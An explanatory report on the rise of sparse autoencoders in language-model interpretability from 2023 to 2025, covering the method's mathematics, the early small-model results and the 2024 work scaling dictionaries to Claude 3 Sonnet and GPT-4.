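# The Sparse Autoencoder Boom of 2023–2025: How Interpretability Research Committed to a Method Before Testing Its Usefulness

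## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it was meant to deliver

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. After promising results in 2023, interpretability teams, training programmes and a startup put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, mostly before anyone had checked whether the method beat simpler tools at practical tasks. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did not beat simpler tools on its own test task, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Whether the field made a mistake depends partly on what the method computes and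 what its users hoped to get from it.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The main stream of activations passing from layer to layer is called the residual stream. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and most of what follows is geometry in such spaces.

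Interpreting a network one neuron at a time sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to dog snouts, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and researchers can learn little about what the model is processing from the fact that it fired.

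One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". On this view an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a direction in activation space, each a is the strength of that feature on the current token, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the strengths are zero. That last condition is sparsity, and the scheme depends on it.

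In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks do learn this arrangement. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

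A pentagon also shows how overlap causes errors. Suppose the five directions each have length one, and the network reads a feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The false readings are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the interference and leaves feature 1 at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, so the subtraction removes both, and the only feature left is feature 2, which is off but has a reading of 0.62 before the subtraction.

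A model can tolerate such collisions if they are rare enough. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* that if two independent features each occur with probability p, exactly one is present about 2p of the time and both are present p² of the time. If each feature occurs once in a thousand tokens, exactly one is present about once in 500 tokens, and both are present once in a million. He also notes that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, distinguishes about 50,000 different tokens with a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so it must be doing some packing of this kind. How far this extends is less clear. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* separates the well-supported claim that models represent many features as directions from the speculative claim that they represent all features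 this way.

One possible way around superposition is to build models without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even training models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this result with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and look for the feature directions after training.

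### From activation to latents and back

The safety company Conjecture had already tried a simple way of doing that on artificial data with known features, in its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give the plainest statement of the method. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix M that has one row for each latent, adds a bias to each result, and sets anything negative to zero:

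c = ReLU(Mx + b)

ReLU is the name for that last operation. The numbers in c are the strengths at which the latents fire. With a negative bias, a latent stays silent until the activation points far enough along its row. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The full set of directions d is called the dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues use the rows of M for both the encoder and the decoder, so the same direction detects a concept and writes it back. Bricken and colleagues let the two directions differ and add a further bias. In both versions, the dictionary usually holds several times as many directions as the activation has numbers.

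That surplus creates a problem, because there are now endless ways to rebuild the same activation exactly. The training objective chooses among them by charging for activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, and the researcher sets α to control how much the penalty counts. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the average loss small over millions or billions of activations, while the language model stays unchanged. Training must also keep the dictionary directions at a fixed length, because otherwise it could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

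Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one token, low. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for training, so the sum of the latents' activation strengths is penalized instead. Some later designs fix the number of active latents.

### A worked example

The table uses a two-dimensional activation x = (1, 1) and a dictionary of three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). It compares five ways of setting the directions' strengths, under a weak and a strong penalty.

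| Strengths (c₁, c₂, c₃) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss at α = 0.16 | Loss at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.320 | 1.600 |
| (0.25, 0, 1.25) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.240 | 1.200 |
| (0.2, 0, 1.2) | (0.92, 0.96) | 0.008 | 1.4 | 0.232 | 1.128 |
| (0, 0, 1.4) | (0.84, 1.12) | 0.04 | 1.4 | 0.264 | 1.160 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.360 | 1.000 |

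The first two rows rebuild the activation perfectly, but neither is best under either penalty. Under the weak penalty, the best possible setting is the third row, with two active latents and a small error. Under the strong penalty, it is the last row, with one active latent and a squared error 25 times larger. An encoder whose rows are the three directions produces this last setting in one pass. Multiplying it by x gives 1, 1 and 1.4, and adding biases of −1, −1 and −0.4 gives 0, 0 and 1.

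Besides making latents fire too rarely, the L1 penalty makes them fire too weakly, as the last two rows show. If only the third latent may fire, the most accurate strength is 1.4, but the penalty lowers it to 1. To reduce such distortions, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues redesigned the encoder in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

There are more powerful algorithms for finding sparse sums. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model, which is itself built from simple layers, could not use.

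The loss has no term for meaning, so a person or another model has to read the text on which a latent fires and propose a name for it. The loss also has no term for what the language model does next, so a latent could in principle reflect a pattern in the training text that the model never uses. This report therefore distinguishes "latent" from "feature", although many papers use "feature" for both.

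### What researchers hoped to do with a dictionary

The largest hope, stated by Elhage and colleagues, was to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model, because a full list would help researchers reason about everything the model might do. Chris Olah, who leads this line of work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), that he wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim concerns the worst case on data nobody has seen, whereas ordinary machine learning deals in average performance on a given distribution of data. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. The plan to list all the features and then inspect the list for dangerous ones became known as enumerative safety, a name that the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* credits to Nanda.

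That essay considers the plan doomed, mainly because a single feature does not show whether a system is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. Elhage and colleagues partly anticipated this problem in a footnote, where they remark that any model which represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so researchers should not expect safe models to lack a "deceptive behaviour" feature. They suggest the subtler claim that no such feature takes part in certain computations. To support that claim, researchers would need to trace how features interact as well as have a dictionary of them.

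Confirming the hope would therefore take several kinds of evidence. The dictionary would have to be close to complete, because a dangerous concept could sit in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Each latent would have to fire whenever the concept in its label is present, and only then. Checking that it fires every time is harder and matters more here, since a deception latent that misses a tenth of deceptions cannot show that the model never deceives. The concepts in the dictionary would also have to predict what the model does.

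A more modest hope was to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. In *Interpretability*, a prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah divided the safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown ones and wanted auditors to be able to catch the unknown ones. Here the sparse autoencoder has an advantage, in principle, over the linear probe, the standard low-compute tool for reading activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, so somebody must first think of the property and collect examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels. Olah also distrusts probes because, in an image model, a probe can seem to find a dog detector in a layer that contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict dogs very well.

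The natural test of a dictionary's usefulness is to give investigators a model with a flaw they do not know about, let some of them use the dictionary, and see whether they find the flaw more often or faster than those using ordinary tools. A collection of surprising latents would not show whether the dictionary is useful, because the person browsing it cannot tell what is missing.

The third hope was exact editing. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one, and a dictionary promises a labelled control for each concept. Cunningham and colleagues write such an edit as

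x′ = x + Σ(c′ᵢ − cᵢ)dᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen latents, c is the current strength of each and c′ the desired one. Everything else in the activation stays as it was, including the part that the autoencoder could not rebuild. If latents match the model's own concepts, the edit should alter one thing and spare the rest. Bricken and colleagues listed the ability to change behaviour "in predictable ways" among the benefits of a good decomposition. To show it, an experimenter has to measure the intended change and the collateral damage together, then compare both with what a rewritten prompt or a direction computed from a few labelled examples achieves.

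### Proxy scores and downstream tasks

None of these tests was easy to run in 2023, so researchers needed another way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Bricken and colleagues report that they looked for a single satisfactory measure and did not find one. They instead considered whether latents looked interpretable on inspection, how many latents were alive and how often they fired, how low the reconstruction error was, and how well the method did on toy models with known answers. Such measures are proxy scores, which describe the quality of a dictionary without reference to any practical use. Researchers working on a young method can hardly do without them, because they are quick enough to guide daily work.

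A downstream task is one that a person can state without mentioning interpretability. This definition comes from the Google DeepMind team's March 2025 report, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Their example was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which someone may want to do without ever having heard of sparse autoencoders. Rebuilding an activation with 50 latents doesn't qualify, because it is a goal only for someone who already wants a sparse autoencoder.

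A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known feature directions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. They trained four leading autoencoder designs on this data, with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, which would normally pass as a respectable reconstruction. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Reconstruction favors features that occur often, but the concepts that matter for safety may well be rare.

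If anything, artificial data of this kind favours the method, since the features exist by construction and are directions, as the hypothesis requires. A real language model has no known list of true features to check a dictionary against, so Smith and colleagues judged dictionaries by what people can do with them, compared with baselines, meaning simpler or existing methods applied to the same task. Without a baseline, a dictionary that caught 90% of harmful requests would look like a success even if a linear probe caught 99%. Ideally the autoencoder would beat the baselines, but coming close while working in a substantially different way would also have counted in its favour.

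## The 2023 results that drew researchers in

The first experiments on sparse autoencoders included baselines, but they mostly compared methods by how easy the results were to interpret, and hardly at all by what people could do with them. Three reports, published between December 2022 and October 2023, set this pattern.

### Recovering known features from artificial data

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of Conjecture, tried the method on a problem whose answer they already knew. They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, making some more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then added up about five features at a time to make artificial activations, and gave the autoencoder only these sums.

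To score a dictionary, they took each true feature, found the dictionary direction closest to it, and averaged the similarities:

MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Here m is the number of true features, and the cosine is 1 when two directions coincide. The initials stand for "mean max cosine similarity". With a dictionary of the right size, L1 penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked well. Even dictionaries eight times too large recovered almost all the features. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that an autoencoder might rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, so they could not tell from a low reconstruction error whether they had found the features.

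The artificial data were easy in one respect, with two features per dimension compared with 32 in the 2026 test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which most designs failed. A commenter on Conjecture's report called the two-to-one ratio very favourable at the time, and Sharkey agreed that real networks probably pack features much more tightly. Another commenter proposed running the method on data that clearly contain few features, as a control, to see whether it would still report many.

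The researchers then studied a six-layer language model they had trained. They had no true features to compare with, so they looked for three signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data: latents that never fire once the dictionary is too large, a range of penalties over which the loss barely changes, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The results did not match those on the artificial data. In the layer they presented as typical, no latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. They took the lack of dead latents as very weak evidence that the model held more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. If so, they warned, extracting the features of a large model might take more compute than training it.

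Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because many readers had given it too much weight. Sharkey also suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported a closer match with the artificial data, but from a tiny language model with a residual stream of 16 numbers.

### Small open models

Cunningham and colleagues, a team of five that Sharkey supervised, moved to language models that other people had trained. They used two from the open Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and needed a way to judge thousands of latents without reading them all. They borrowed a procedure from OpenAI researchers, who had developed it for neurons:

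1. GPT-4 reads five passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the explanation and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each token of ten other passages, half of them picked for strong activity and half at random.
3. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the latent's interpretability score.

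The team scored 150 latents per layer and did the same for four alternatives: the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard statistical methods. In the early layers of the smaller model, the latents scored clearly higher than the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in the final layer they scored only minimally higher than the alternatives. The team thought that either the autoencoders or the scoring procedure might work less well in later layers, where a latent's effect on the output often explains it better than the text it fires on.

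The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it. The one that scored −0.11 had the label "actions performed by a subject or object", which did not help predict when it would fire.

A second experiment tested whether the latents affect the model's behavior. The model had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, saved the strengths of the latents, and copied some of those strengths into a run on the original sentence. They measured how close the edited model's predictions came to those of the Vanessa run. In layer 11 of the larger model, editing latents brought the predictions equally close with fewer and smaller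 changes than editing PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the sparser dictionaries lost more information, so the predictions stayed further from those of the Vanessa run even after many edits.

This was the closest any of the three reports came to testing steering. It showed that a sparse dictionary localises one well-studied behaviour better than PCA, but did not compare the dictionary with a rewritten prompt or a direction computed from labelled examples.

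Cunningham and colleagues were open about their method's limitations. When they replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means its uncertainty about the next token went from about that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 40. The method also worked poorly on the MLP layers, the parts of a language model that consist of ordinary neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score. When the team varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy changed smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate a natural number of active latents. They read this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

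### One layer, 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model in far more depth. It had a single layer with 512 neurons, and they called it perhaps "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and concentrated on one with 4,096. They used 8 billion activations for training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had used 5 to 50 million.

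Their detailed case studies cover four latents, which they admit to having cherry-picked because simple rules can recognise the text in question. For each one they scored strings by

log( P(string | context) / P(string) )

which is high when a string is much more likely in the proposed context than in text generally. For DNA, for example, the first probability treats the string as random letters from A, T, C and G. They then checked how well the latent's activity followed this score, whether the same latent turned up in a second model trained from a different random start, and whether any neuron already did the same job.

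| Latent | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with its match in the second model | Most similar neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Fires on a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 | Fires on DNA only as a tiny share of its activity |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | The same neuron as for Arabic |

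Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active, so its activity is good evidence of Arabic script. The latent also misses some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead, so its inactivity is weaker evidence that Arabic is absent.

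The researchers also tested how the latent affected the model's output. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers one to ten, the samples changed in line with the label. Since the autoencoder's training loss does not depend on the model's outputs, a latent whose effect matches its label probably reflects something in the model as well as a pattern in the text.

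The most surprising result involved base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 and the dictionary of 4,096 had three, an example of what the researchers called feature splitting. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes readable text. It had looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, so it was the kind of unexpected finding that researchers hoped dictionaries would produce, though a small one.

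### Ratings of typical latents

To test whether the rest of the dictionary was as clear, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rate latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the text that activates them most, so Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, divided into intervals, and scored each interval against a single interpretation. Scores went up to 14, based on his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and its consistency with both the activating text and the effect on outputs. Across 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis.

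The gap is very large, and the blinding and the sampling across activation strengths make it more convincing than a set of hand-picked examples. Still, it comes from a single rater who was also an author, and it measures whether a latent makes sense to a person. Latents also scored higher than neurons in the automated checks, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then judged which next tokens that latent or neuron should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

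To test whether an autoencoder would find tidy patterns in any model's activations, the team randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. One reader who browsed the same latents online was surprised at how clean they looked. Neither the team nor the reader gave a score for interpretability, so this control does not show how much of it came from the text.

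Bricken and colleagues measured completeness by replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction, which kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. The loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had deleted the layer's output. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. They advised taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt", since each further gain may require many more latents. Larger dictionaries also revealed rarer latents, which suggested to them that they had not found all the features of even this tiny model.

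They saw their choice of model as a further limit. With only one layer, a latent acts almost directly on the output, which makes its effects easy to read but the result less likely to carry over to deeper models. They relied on work by Cunningham and colleagues for reassurance that the result did carry over.

### Why the results persuaded

By October 2023, researchers had good evidence that latents in small models were easier to interpret than neurons and that some latents influenced outputs in the expected way. None of the three reports included a test on a downstream task. The largest model in any of them had 410 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020.

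The results were still persuasive, largely because polysemantic neurons had blocked the field for years. Researchers can't explain how the parts of a model work together without knowing what the parts are, and this method seemed to identify them. Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the field's agenda would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", which the leading AI companies knew how to handle. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, Bricken and colleagues went further, saying that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science. They were more careful in the paper itself, where they estimated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters and might take more compute to train than the model under study. Even a complete solution to superposition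 would leave the problem of turning millions of small observations into an understanding of the whole model.

The method was also easy to copy. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Conjecture's code was proprietary, but *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023) reproduced the artificial-data result with public code and mentioned two other replications, one at Anthropic. By mid-July, posts that linked to Conjecture's report described a replication in small transformers, more than 600 apparently monosemantic latents in a small language model, and better automated scores for the method than for its alternatives.

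Neel Nanda, an outside commentator on the Anthropic paper, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and released it with a tutorial. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, he wrote that the core results seemed to replicate and that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. He also found that more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

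Several teams reached similar results within a year, but they were not fully independent, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared. Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report, and an Anthropic researcher wrote beneath it that the company was already doing very similar work. Sharkey later guessed that the report had sped up Anthropic's line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. The agreement shows that the method worked for different teams, but those teams shared much the same assumptions about what a good result would look like.

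News of the work spread well beyond specialists. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, said that Anthropic had successfully dissected a larger AI that a smaller one was simulating. This vivid description of superposition presents a hypothesis as a finding.

Other readers were more guarded. One accepted that latents were much more interpretable than neurons but was unsure how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. A second asked how anyone would know whether the method had succeeded on a frontier model. A third argued that in a one-layer model, a latent that fires on "the" in materials science writing may simply be a direction that makes words like "magnetic" and "coupling" more likely. That would explain why such an odd category exists, but the explanation must fail somewhere in a deep model,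 where most layers affect the output through later ones.

Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to the field, but he listed serious problems with them in his retrospective comment on Conjecture's report. The latents were probably too fine-grained and probably did not match the units that the model itself uses, and a dictionary did not show how the latents interact.

Another reader preferred a rival technique for changing a model's behaviour. A paper on "representation engineering", published in the same week as Anthropic's, had shown that adding a vector to a model's activations could make it more honest or more deceptive. Bricken and colleagues had shown that they could push their model's output towards Arabic by keeping one latent's activation high, but they had not compared this with adding a vector found by a simpler method.

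## Scaling to production models in 2024

The largest language model in the 2023 reports had 410 million parameters, so nobody knew whether the method would work on commercial models. In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote that its two main goals were to do further basic science on sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. Anthropic published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model, in May, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in June. Both companies trained dictionaries of more than ten million latents, many of them easy to interpret, but did much less to find out what the dictionaries could be used for.

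### Three redesigned encoders

The L1 penalty weakens the latents that fire, as the worked example in the first section showed. Three new encoders avoided this effect, called shrinkage, by determining whether a latent fires separately from estimating how strongly it fires.

The first was Google DeepMind's Gated autoencoder, which computes two numbers for each latent:

c = 1[g > 0] × ReLU(m)

The bracket equals 1 if the gate value g is positive and 0 otherwise, while m sets the strength. Both g and m come from the same encoder direction, with different scales and biases, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gate. In the worked example, the encoder's raw values for the three latents were 1, 1 and 1.4. If the gate subtracts 1, 1 and 0.4 from these, g is positive only for the third latent, which then fires at its full value of 1.4.

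Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders typically needed half as many active latents as standard autoencoders to reconstruct activations equally well. When they corrected only how strongly latents activated in a standard autoencoder, they recovered a small part of this improvement, so most of it came from better directions.

OpenAI chose a simpler design called TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took from earlier work on image data and other small problems. It works as follows:

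1. Subtract a learned bias from the activation and multiply the result by the encoder matrix, which gives one number per latent.
2. Keep the k largest numbers and set all the others to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining number by its latent's dictionary direction, add up the results and add the bias back.
4. Train the weights to minimise the squared reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.

With k = 1, the worked example again gives 0, 0 and 1.4. Researchers can now choose L0 directly instead of adjusting a penalty until L0 comes out right. However, every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated its context, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, 2024) later introduced a variant that fixes only the average number of latents per token across a batch.

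Google DeepMind's second design, JumpReLU, also lets the number vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold θ. A raw value above θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero. The training loss penalises the count of active latents itself:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A count normally has no useful gradient, but its average over many activations does, because raising a threshold slightly switches off a few borderline firings. The gradient of the average loss with respect to a threshold is therefore

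(average reconstruction error that a borderline firing saves − λ) × (density of raw values at the threshold)

Training estimates this quantity from raw values in a narrow window around the threshold. If borderline firings reduce the error by more than λ, training lowers the threshold to let more of them through. Otherwise, it raises the threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated autoencoders at the same L0, and as well as TopK or slightly better. The team called this "a mild improvement". Anthropic later adapted JumpReLU for work in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

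The redesigns did not make latents noticeably easier to understand. Raters judged 342 latents from Gated and standard autoencoders on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the JumpReLU study, five raters gave 405 ratings and found the three new designs about equally interpretable.

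Both DeepMind papers acknowledged the limits of such measurements. In the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed way to assess whether latents were useful for downstream tasks. In a statement on possible misuse, they judged that existing tools, such as fine-tuning, would usually be more practical and effective for misuse than sparse autoencoders. If so, those tools were probably also better for people with good intentions.

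### Training millions of latents

Many latents in large dictionaries go unused. A latent that does not fire receives no training signal, so it tends to stay inactive. Both companies counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty for Anthropic's three dictionaries, and the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size.

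| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary thus had more live latents than Anthropic's largest, though it had fewer than half as many in total. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. To reduce this, they started training with each latent's encoder direction pointing the same way as its dictionary direction. They also added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents miss, which increases training compute by about 10%.

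Both companies also looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict how results improve with more computing power. AI companies already used such laws to plan language model training. The computing power needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a team with a fixed amount must choose between a larger dictionary and a longer run. Templeton and colleagues found that, with the best combination of latents and steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law as computing power increased. The best number of latents seemed to grow somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these results to decide how long to train the largest dictionary.

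Gao and colleagues went further and fitted a formula for the error on GPT-4 after full training, with n latents in the dictionary and k active on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.30 for one 128 times larger. In both cases, about 0.20 comes from the second term, which does not contain n, so on this fit a larger dictionary alone would not remove that part of the error. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain another kind of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

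"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (Gao et al., 2024) found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, which made the method harder to apply to frontier models.

These laws helped engineers plan, but they predicted only reconstruction error or training loss. Templeton and colleagues called the loss a useful proxy because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they admitted that they had no "ground truth" objective to optimise. In one of their experiments, a different sparsity penalty improved the proxy measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they did not know. Gao and colleagues gave the extreme case of a dictionary with infinitely many directions, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single latent but would teach researchers nothing.

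### What the dictionaries left out

To measure how the remaining error affected GPT-4's predictions, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activations at one layer, about five-sixths of the way through, with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same dictionary kept 98.2% of the layer's contribution to prediction on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used. That measure compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero, which damages the residual stream so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. The compute figure describes the same result but is easier to relate to what people value in a model. GPT-4 was valuable because it was better than models trained with far less compute, and this dictionary lost an improvement in prediction that had taken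 90% of the training compute to achieve.

The dictionaries for Claude explained at least 65% of the variance in activations at the middle layer, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token. Templeton and colleagues checked the dictionaries against lists of concepts the model could recall. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

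Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance of inclusion. Several broader latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City. An auditor who reads one label at a time would miss a concept represented this way.

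This was a serious problem for the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Templeton and colleagues thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger than what they had found, and that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, estimated that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents. It also reported that many of the latents already found showed no clear pattern.

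### What the latents in Claude responded to

Templeton and colleagues presented latents far more sophisticated than those from the one-layer model of 2023. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another fired on programming errors such as a misspelt variable name, a division by zero, or an invalid input to a function. It responded to similar bugs in three programming languages but not to typing errors in English prose. When the researchers forced this latent to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. Forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

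The case studies were hand-picked, so the team also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Another Claude model wrote an explanation of each one and used the explanation to predict its activity. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. Most also did not duplicate individual neurons, since 82% of the latents sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

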